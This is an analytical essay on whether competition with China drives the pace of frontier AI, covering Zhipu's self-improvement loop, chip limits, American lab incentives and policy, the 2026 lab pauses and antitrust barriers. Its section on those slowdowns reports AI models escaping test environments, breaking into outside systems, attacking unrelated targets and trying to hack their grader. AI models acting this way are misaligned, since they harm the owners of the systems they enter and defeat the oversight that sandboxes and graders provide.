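The announcement also defines "fully self-training". Each new GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built, and the loop has three parts:

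- Models produce training data, for instance by competing against themselves, and computers, other models and occasional human spot checks filter the results.
- AI agents turn real tasks into practice tasks, try them out and write the tests that decide whether an attempt has succeeded.
- Models help write and improve the software that trains and runs them.

This is a plan for recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the ordinary sense, since better models would improve the next round of training. It is not yet full RSI because people still choose the goal and check some of the data.

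Zhipu sold the shares to at least six investors independent of the company, and it had already raised HK$31.4 billion in July. The company said in its announcement that it raised the money when it did because the business was growing faster than planned and new computing capacity takes time to deploy. According to *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI* (陈, 2026), Zhipu's revenue in the first half of the year grew by nearly 400% to 954 million yuan, most of it from selling access to its models. A company in this position would have good reason to improve its models quickly even if the government had no view on RSI.

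### What Zhipu's agents did

Four days after announcing the fundraising, Zhipu reported a first result. The company had to run a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. An agent powered by another of its models, GLM-5.3, helped build and tune the software that answers users' requests. In under two weeks, the system's throughput (the amount of work it does in a given time) tripled, according to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026). Tang said it reached 3.2 times its starting level.

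APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* describes some of the agent's work. When users sent very long inputs, the system split them across chips and merged the results, and rounding errors built up with each merge. The agent traced the errors to the merging step by comparing different routes through the calculation. It also found that moving stored data between chips added more than 30% to the running time in some cases, because part of the program held a lock that stopped the transfer from running alongside other work. After the fix, the added time fell below 1%. A third piece of code was doing the same calculation four times, and the agent's version ran 1.71 times as fast.

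Zhipu's engineers made this possible by changing the feedback the agent received. A 20% drop in throughput shows that something is wrong but not where, so they gave the agent quick, specific tests that showed whether a calculation was correct, which step took the most time, and whether a proposed fix worked. Zhipu thinks these tests may also be useful for training the next model.

People still set the goals, built the testing environment and reviewed high-risk changes. Tang said the agent did most of the work (吕, 2026, *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*). But APPSO credits the Zhipu team with several of the broader design choices, such as storing some numbers less precisely to save memory. It is therefore unclear how much of the threefold gain would have happened without the agent. The agent reached roughly the second level of the five-level scale that Chinese researchers proposed the same month, because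 it chose how to pursue an improvement that people had requested.

The agent tripled throughput mostly by helping Zhipu catch up on new hardware, and gains of that size will be much harder to repeat. Zhipu started from the first working version of a model on unfamiliar chips, where many inefficiencies remained. It ended with a cost per unit of text close to that of mainstream Nvidia systems, which other engineers had already spent years tuning. The agent also improved how a finished model runs, without making the model itself more capable. The tripling therefore needs careful interpretation in the simple model of an intelligence explosion, where it is worth about 1.6 doublings of software quality and makes two weeks of work look like an explosion.

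Tang considers full recursive self-improvement still far off, but says that a minimal loop is running, in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model. Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August covers the work of a whole company, whereas Zhipu's report covers one engineering project. Zhipu's report is good evidence that a leading Chinese lab is attempting self-improvement, but weak evidence that the lab is close to matching American labs at it.

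Other Chinese work supports the same conclusion. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported a system that recorded how agents used tools and fed the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was generating 80% of its new code. Qian describes both cases and notes that neither organization used the term RSI. Automating programming is profitable whatever a company believes about AGI, so labs can start on self-improvement without deciding to race for it.

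### What the chips permit

American export controls and smaller budgets limit how much computing power Chinese labs can buy. The Washington think tank Brookings reports in *China is running multiple AI races* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Chinese lab Zhipu expects to spend about $3 billion from its September fundraising on model development and infrastructure by mid-2028. Other Chinese companies are spending too, so this comparison does not measure the gap between the countries, but it shows how much smaller an individual Chinese lab's budget can be.

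Chinese labs have responded by getting more from each chip. Some use models that activate only part of their network for each request. DeepSeek developed a model that compares each piece of text with only selected parts of the rest, and Alibaba and Moonshot store numbers in less precise formats that need less memory. These methods have kept Chinese models competitive, though distillation from American models may also have helped.

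A shortage of chips would hurt most in a software-driven intelligence explosion. In the simple model, the number of chips determines how much research a country can do. If two countries start with equally good software and neither learns from the other, the one with half the chips takes twice as long for each doubling. At r = 1.2, ten doublings would take the country with more chips about three years and the other about six. A Chinese government that believed in this kind of explosion would have a strong reason to get every advanced chip it could.

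China's government has not acted as if it were racing to self-improving AI. After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of the chip to favor domestic manufacturers, according to Brookings. This is among the best evidence against a state race, because China gave up computing power it could have bought. A government that expected recursive self-improvement to decide within a year or two which country led permanently would be unlikely to make that sacrifice to help its chip industry. The decision makes sense for a government that expects a long competition and worries that Washington could cut off supplies again.

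Domestic chips have since become more useful. Zhipu said it trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, without any Nvidia chips, as the Korean reporter Jinju Hong notes. GLM-5.3 followed in August. The newsletter Interconnects, in *GLM-5.3*, placed it roughly at the frontier on tests of coding agents, though it is a third the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Zhipu achieved this by extending the later stages of training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Automated research depends heavily on coding agents, so these results matter more for self-improvement than a high score in general knowledge would.

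China's domestic chip supply still has weaknesses. Zhipu's engineers had to work around limited memory, slow connections between chips and immature software, with little documentation for some problems. China also has fewer chips than the United States, and matching Nvidia's cost per unit of text does not change that. Zhipu's announcement describes current access to good computing power as "relatively favorable", so a shortage does not fully describe every company's situation. But Zhipu used its 100,000 chips to serve customers, and chips cannot run research experiments while they do that. In six days GLM-5.3-Flash processed more than 62 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

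### Another route to self-improvement

Limited compute may also influence what Chinese scientists think AGI requires. Qian finds that many of them expect it to come from AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described a loop in which a model learns to understand language, images and physical objects, predicts what will happen if it acts, acts through a robot body, and learns from the result.

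Each part of the loop has prominent supporters. The chief executive of MiniMax says AGI has to handle more than text. The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expects "world models", which predict how an environment will change, to become the main path to AGI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, considers robots crucial for AI to understand the physical world. Chinese companies are building software "brains" for robots, and local governments have paid for training sites where hundreds of robots practice tasks and generate data.

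This approach suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Qian suggests that Chinese researchers have taken it partly because they believe in it, partly because the government is interested in robots for a shrinking workforce, and partly because they lack compute. She expects the physical loop to close much more slowly than the software loop that American labs describe, because robots have to act in real time. If she is right, the two countries are partly pursuing different goals, and their competition is a race only in a loose sense.

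Events since the spring have weakened this reading but not refuted it. The clearest example is Zhipu, whose chief executive described the robot loop. In September 2026 the company defined RSI as models that produce their own data, practice tasks and infrastructure, which can all be done inside a data center. Qian had already noticed that Zhipu treated coding agents as central and was only beginning to invest in physical AI. The labs that want both may start with software because it gives faster feedback.

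### Which reading fits best

Analysts who think China isn't racing to superintelligence describe its government more accurately. The Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and building AI into phones, cars and robots. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgment about superintelligence specifically. The AI Plus targets, the limits on chip imports and the tone of the *Qiushi* essay are all consistent with this view.

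However, some of the older evidence for this view no longer holds. Until early 2026, national plans did not name AGI as a goal, and DeepSeek, and perhaps Alibaba, seemed to be exceptions among companies that rarely discussed it. The Five-Year Plan has since named AGI, and Zhipu has used RSI to raise billions of dollars. It was also reasonable then to doubt that a Chinese lab could build near-frontier models without Nvidia. In 2024, Aschenbrenner said that China's leaders were not yet aware of AGI's importance, but the Party's journal now discusses an intelligence explosion.

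The Jamestown Foundation was therefore right in 2025 about the direction of policy, and right that frontier research and widespread use can support each other. Zhipu's customers help pay for its next model, and their tasks can supply training data. But Jamestown's larger claim, that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy, depends on counting almost every general-purpose model as a step toward AGI. By that standard, any government that promoted chatbots would be racing toward AGI. The evidence better fits Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not fully persuaded that it will change everything.

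The case for a race is stronger among the companies. Zhipu wants to build self-improving AI, as the leading American labs do, and its announcements came within weeks of OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern. 澎湃新闻 wrote that the first company to get its models to help build their successors would improve at a compounding speed, which is the second premise applied to companies. But that was a newspaper's commentary for investors, and Zhipu competes for customers and capital with Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as the American labs. The Chinese companies are racing, but it is hard to show that they are racing the United States more than one another.

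### What would settle it

How the Chinese government allocates scarce chips is better evidence for choosing between these readings than official speeches, which contain quotations to support each of them. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach RSI would keep its lead, it would probably direct most of the best domestic chips to one or two labs, allow imports of whatever Nvidia chips Washington approved for sale, and accept slower progress on AI Plus. If it mainly wanted AI used throughout the economy, it would leave the chips spread among cloud providers, factories and many competing labs.

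Secrecy would be another sign of a state race. Zhipu's agent found the rounding errors in software that anyone can use, and the fix is now in the public version, so American labs can use it too. The company also planned to let people download GLM-5.3 two weeks after its launch. A government that thought a lead of a few months could become permanent would have strong reason to stop this sharing. If Chinese labs suddenly closed their best models and stopped describing how they built them, with no commercial explanation, the evidence for a state race would be much stronger.

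One could test Qian's account by looking at where Chinese labs pursuing self-improvement get their training data. If a growing share came from robots and factories, China would be following its own route. If most of it came from code and simulated tasks, as in Zhipu's plan, Chinese labs would be pursuing much the same thing as OpenAI and Anthropic, but with fewer chips.

A secret program could escape all these observations for a time. Published plans reveal little about what a government wants to hide, and the import limits date from before the latest Chinese results. But a program large enough to compete at the frontier would need an enormous number of chips, and it would be difficult to hide taking them from companies that now depend on them for revenue. China's leaders could also openly change course and decide to race. Chinese companies are already trying to build self-improving AI, so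 the government could concentrate resources on existing work and get results much sooner than if it started from nothing.

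## What drives development in the United States

If every Chinese lab closed tomorrow, the leading American labs would probably keep developing AI at close to their present speed for at least a year. Each has an American competitor within a few months of it, and customers and investors who expect better models. This counts heavily against the fifth premise, that competition with China sets the pace of frontier development. That competition affects American policy more than it affects the labs' pace, because companies and officials cite it as a reason not to slow AI down.

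The American half of the fourth premise is only partly true. Leading American labs think RSI is close and that it matters who is ahead. The US government also talks about a race, but under President Trump it has mostly meant a race to sell American technology, and it has relaxed its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

### Three meanings of "central driver"

Calling the race with China the central driver of frontier AI could mean that the race is the only cause of its pace. Few people would defend that claim, and one other cause is enough to refute it.

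People who say the race drives AI development could also mean that it is the largest cause, but there is no good way to rank the causes of AI progress, because they multiply one another instead of adding up. A lab needs chips, researchers and money, and would halt without any one of them, so in a sense each is responsible for all of the progress.

The most useful meaning of "the race drives development" is that development would be markedly slower, or take a different direction, without the race. A slowdown of a few percent wouldn't count, but taking 18 months to make a year's progress would. This meaning is also the one that matters for policy, because it concerns what governments would gain by ending the race.

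The test can mislead when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If a lab would hurry just as much with only Chinese competitors or only American ones, removing either group would change nothing, and neither would seem to matter. So we also need to ask whether the lab would still hurry if its American competitors disappeared and the Chinese labs remained.

### Customers and investors

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg called AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He wrote that companies copy one another's innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model they can get for their money. He used this to argue for helping American labs against foreign ones, but his reasoning is about customers and would hold if every competitor were American.

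AI models lose their value quickly, according to OpenAI's own figures. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in proposals to the White House science office for a national AI plan that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. The price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At that rate, a lab that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something its competitors offered for a small fraction of the price. The 150-fold fall came before January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model made many Americans take Chinese competition seriously.

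Lehane's document also contains a commercial argument for spending ever more. It describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. A company can justify this spending indefinitely only if the value of each step grows at least as fast as its cost. Lehane wrote that OpenAI believes the value grows even faster, though he gave no figures. A company that believes this has a reason to make each larger investment whether or not China has an AI industry.

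Meta is one of the four companies behind the $650 billion of AI spending announced for 2026. It can pay for its share out of advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic depends more on outside investors. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) records its initial public offering on November 19. The Information reported that the company had raised its 2026 revenue forecast by 20% but now expected to take longer to bring in more cash than it spends, so its planned costs had presumably grown even faster than its sales. A company in that position has to persuade investors that its models will stay near the frontier.

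Government funding is tiny by comparison. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 request is about 0.3% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Defense contracts do not pay for frontier AI, though fear of China has helped defense contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI win work.

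Chinese labs have so far taken few large customers from their American rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that his company had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a site that summarizes a technology talk show. He has an interest in saying so, and he was speaking six months before Moonshot released Kimi-K3. Free Chinese models probably hold prices down, especially for customers who would accept a model slightly worse than the best.

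A race with China also doesn't explain the scale of the spending very well. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that American computing power is ten times China's and that the ratio is growing. Someone who expected a decisive advantage from AI might still want a bigger lead. But competition between American companies is a simpler explanation, since Google's chips count toward the American lead but don't help Meta compete with Google.

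### What the founders believe

Commercial pressure alone would not have created these labs, because there was little to sell when they began. *Transformer* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Altman and his co-founders had started OpenAI two years earlier. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were alarmed by how fast it was moving, so they were responding to an American rival.

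In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why people worried about AI would build it. He began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up the search for treatments. He came to think that how dangerous AI would be depended on how developers behaved, and that a careful company could lead others to be more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". His main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

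The strategy works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field." A lab founded to make AI safer therefore has its own reason to keep up with the frontier, and it pushes the frontier forward by doing so. It would still have this reason if China stopped developing AI, as long as OpenAI, Google and Meta continued.

Zuckerberg holds nearly opposite beliefs but also thinks it matters enormously which lab leads. He wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence and thinks the safest world is one in which many such systems check one another. He believes most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and that if those labs lead, power will shift from individuals to institutions. To take the lead, both men would first have to beat other American labs.

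China is part of Amodei's case for continuing to build AI. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In November he gave three reasons for rejecting a halt, only the first of which relates to China: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely.

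These reasons may not carry equal weight. Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and the benefits could wait that long. So competition with China may well limit how long he would be willing to slow down, even though it doesn't explain why Anthropic builds frontier AI.

### The pull of automated research

A lab with no competitors would still be tempted to automate its research, because a model that writes code and runs experiments lets each researcher do more. The lab can also try the model internally before selling it. Amodei believes AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has been the main reason for faster progress since about the summer of 2026. If so, some of the present pace comes from tools labs already have, and would continue even if labs had less reason to hurry.

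Competition makes the temptation to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI) much harder to resist. Zuckerberg writes that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't let its AI direct substantial compute toward that "will inherently fall behind". He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. At that ratio, a lab with just over 1% of the world's compute could outdo everyone else combined, provided nobody else found the same savings. He describes such a lead as the route to the single, unchecked superintelligence he fears, and concludes that Meta and others must put enough compute into RSI to stay competitive while keeping most of their compute for people's own goals.

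This reasoning applies the second and third premises of the race argument to companies. Pachocki gave much the same reason for OpenAI's pursuit of RSI, and it doesn't depend on the rival's nationality. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* goes further and describes the existing AGI race as one "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

Zuckerberg's figure of 100 is a thought experiment, and a lab that doubted it could reasonably put less into self-improvement. But a lab can't easily tell whether its competitors will find such savings, and a wrong guess would seriously set it back.

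### What Washington means by winning

The Biden administration came close to believing the first two premises. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress should concern all Americans and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer reports that important officials later came to think AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also describes a belief among American policymakers that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins.

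These officials acted on their beliefs mainly by slowing China down. That is one way to compete, but it doesn't make American labs go faster and, if anything, gives them more time.

Trump kept the language of a race but changed the policy. On his first day in office, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His administration's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster and using more AI in government. Under the plan, federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). A legislative framework that the White House proposed in 2026 would go further, overriding state AI laws and creating no new regulator, according to AGORA's summary (*White House National Policy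 Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

The Trump administration's chip export policy is better evidence of what it believes. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic representative who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The administration nevertheless relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200. Amodei compared such exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

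Washington was willing to sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip, and Beijing was reluctant to buy it. Two governments racing to self-improving AI would do the reverse. In particular, a government that expected self-improving AI to decide permanently which country led would hardly sell advanced chips to its rival.

The sales make more sense if winning means gaining market share. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, software and models. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Their position is coherent, but it drops the second premise, because a country gains market share gradually and can lose it again. The administration may also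 want something to bargain with in trade talks.

Trump's remarks suggest little fear of being overtaken. In August 2026 he said the United States was "way ahead of number two", according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying in September that it was leading China "and will continue to do so". In *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, Tuquero (2026) rated a similar claim from January half true because experts put the lead at only a few months.

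Trump has cited the US lead over China as a reason to avoid rules that might endanger it, although a large lead would leave room for caution. In 2026 he postponed an executive order on AI, saying it could make the country less competitive with China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release, according to a news article reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Concern about China may also partly explain why the order made sharing voluntary.

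Zuckerberg reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that the American lead is small. He warns that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. He is more careful than the president, though, in allowing that taking longer might be safer when American labs are more than a few months ahead.

### Who uses the argument about China

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, argues that technology companies promote the story of a race for their own purposes, including to avoid regulation. One co-author's summary of the evidence for Transformer begins in 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

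In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz then launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

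In his submission, Lehane cited China as a reason for two policy changes. He wrote that China could benefit if American states passed their own AI laws, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He counted 781 proposed state bills and asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047, if they cooperated voluntarily. The second change was to let AI companies train on copyrighted material. Both changes would save OpenAI money even if China had no AI labs. Yet Lehane judged that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models".

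OpenAI used the argument before it had a product to protect. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Politicians have been receptive to the idea of a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies a common belief that American AI companies' work promotes the country's values and interests. In July 2025, Axios'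 *AI's global race in the dark* reported that calls to "beat China" came largely from inside the industry.

This shows that the argument is useful to the people who make it. They may still believe it, and Transformer accepts that some do. Transformer's own main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, which also supported some of the think tanks and congressional fellows that the article describes as influencing Biden's policy.

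One way to test sincerity is to look for cases where a company loses money by acting on its belief. Anthropic gave up some revenue in September 2025 when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China and other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier company had done so. In a paper on two possible outcomes of the US–China competition by 2028, Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. This is weaker evidence, because both measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

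Other companies use the same race to argue for different policies. Nvidia, which makes chips, thinks America wins by selling them abroad. Meta wants to keep the chip controls but opposes restricting distillation or delaying American releases. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accuses Anthropic of using export controls as "a rhetorical cudgel" to win regulation that would entrench its own position. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a center at Fudan University is also suspicious of Anthropic, because the company published its June report on the case for being able to slow down only days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion.

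When each company concludes that the race with China requires what the company already wanted, the race explains little about why the company wanted it. Even an executive who sincerely fears China can choose a release date because of what Google is about to launch.

Even insincere warnings about China could speed up AI development if they blocked laws that would have slowed it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but it is hard to know how much such warnings contributed. The bill would have required testing before release but would not have limited how fast labs could train new models. The warnings have probably had little effect on the pace of research so far. Their effect could become much larger if Congress considered a law that limited that pace.

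### If the Chinese labs stopped

An American frontier lab has to worry first about its closest competitors, which are other American labs. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), writes that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the Chinese labs stopped, OpenAI would still have Anthropic and Google just behind or just ahead of it, and its customers and researchers could still leave for a competitor. Prices might fall more slowly without free Chinese models, which would leave the American labs with more money to invest.

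The end of Chinese competition would take longer to affect US politics. Export controls on China would lose much of their purpose. Companies could no longer tell Congress that a safety law would hand the lead to Beijing, and the case for overriding state laws would have to rest on domestic grounds. If Congress then limited the pace of development, the loss of Chinese competition would have slowed AI indirectly. But Congress might not act, since the companies would still have their money, lobbyists and other arguments. Competition with China therefore matters more as a reason not to slow AI development than as a reason to speed it up.

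Suppose instead that all but one of the American labs closed and the Chinese labs carried on. The remaining American lab could slow down for months without losing its lead. Its customers would have no better model to switch to, and investors would have no other American frontier lab to fund. It would have much more freedom to be careful than any lab has today.

It is less clear whether the company would use that freedom, because its founders would still believe in the technology and automating research would still make its work cheaper. OpenAI was already moving fast enough to alarm some of its own researchers before ChatGPT created a mass market. American competition passes the test for a central driver more clearly than competition with China does, but belief in the technology might keep development fast even without American competition.

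### The slowdowns of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Over the next six months, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that they could slow down on their own, at least briefly.

The first slowdowns followed accidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to other systems, after the company accidentally left the models connected to the internet. A Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and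 Ortutay, 2026).

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that every major lab had by then disclosed recent security incidents. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards. Meanwhile, its product teams stopped developing new features.

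OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1. This time it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November.

No accident prompted Anthropic's next slowdown. On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

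Both companies paused without waiting for Chinese labs or each other. This shows that American labs can slow down somewhat even if Chinese labs don't, but not which rivals influence them more. After an accident, a pause may help a lab compete, because a lab that can't contain its own models is easier to steal from and more likely to attract regulators.

The pauses were also short compared with the leads they put at risk. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American lab, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. If a lab three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab stopped completely while both continued at their old pace, the American rival would catch up in three months and the Chinese lab in nine.

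| Length of the stop | Position against the American rival | Position against the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | about 1.5 months ahead | about 7.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | 9 months behind | 3 months behind |

If the lab stopped for six weeks, it would stay ahead of both its American competitors and China. After six months, an American company would have overtaken it, but China would still be behind. Chinese competition would decide the outcome only if the lab stopped for longer, or if all the American labs stopped together. The Chinese lab might take longer to catch up than the table's estimate, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from.

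The real pauses hurt labs less than a complete stop would. OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, and a lab that delays pretraining can keep improving its existing models and use the freed chips to serve customers. Over a year, these substitutes would help less. Customers whose contracts ran out would compare the lab's old model with its rivals' new ones, researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would leave, and investors would ask why they were paying for data centers that the lab was not using to train better models. Competitors would also have time to change their plans and take advantage, which they can't do in six weeks.

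Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the early pauses were a good first step but that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than ad hoc decisions. A company can end an ad hoc pause whenever it chooses, so a rival can't count on it and has little reason to slow down in return.

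A better test of China's influence would be to offer all the leading American labs a chance to slow down together for a year, with the government's approval and a guarantee that none would cheat. None would then lose ground to the others, so if they still refused because of China, the fifth premise would look much stronger than it does now. In his September essay, Amodei asks for coordination among companies in democratic countries but notes that some forms of it are legally difficult without government support, so the labs have not yet had to make that choice.

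## Who would have to take part, and where they stand

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down for a few weeks, but neither could stop for a year without falling behind its competitors. A longer slowdown needs someone who can restrain several developers at once. Congress could do that with a law if rivalry among American companies is driving the pace of development. A law would not remove fear of China, so if that fear is driving the pace, the US would need an agreement with the Chinese government.

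The evidence suggests that competition with one another is the main pressure on American AI labs to move quickly, while fear of China discourages the US government from restraining them. If an agreement with China didn't bind the companies, they would keep racing one another. But the US might never pass a law binding them unless it had an agreement with China.

### Limits in one country

A national law would slow every American lab at once, whatever the labs' motives, so none would lose customers or researchers to a domestic competitor that kept going.

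Washington has already used some of this power. In 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls this a secret, de facto licensing system. But delaying a release does little to slow RSI, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. A law meant to slow RSI would have to cover training and internal use as well.

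Foreign developers could make a national law ineffective by catching up. If Chinese labs kept their present pace, they would catch up after the following times, based on the shortest, average and longest leads Epoch AI has measured.

| Pace of American labs under the law | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the present pace | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |
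| Half the present pace | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |

If the US lead were of average length, a law that slowed US labs by a quarter could stay in force for more than two years before Chinese labs caught up. They might catch up sooner if they had more chips or if AI sped up their research.

Astral Codex Ten argues that AI safety measures would affect the race with China so little that "even the sign is uncertain". This is plausible for testing and reporting rules, but a law that halved the pace of research would set the US back much more.

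Another weakness of rules on releases is that the administration's framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. If Anthropic's release of a model is delayed, an American customer can download a Moonshot model instead.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

An agreement among the leading American labs would remove the pressure they put on each other, and they could make one without waiting for Congress. Some labs say they want one. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

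Competition law makes it difficult for an agreement between companies to be lawful. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. If companies agree to produce less or to hold back better products, their customers pay more for worse products. American courts usually find a plain agreement to limit output illegal without considering whether it had a good purpose. Executives can go to prison for making one, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

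Safety is a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that the Sherman Act makes no general exception for goods and services that may be dangerous.

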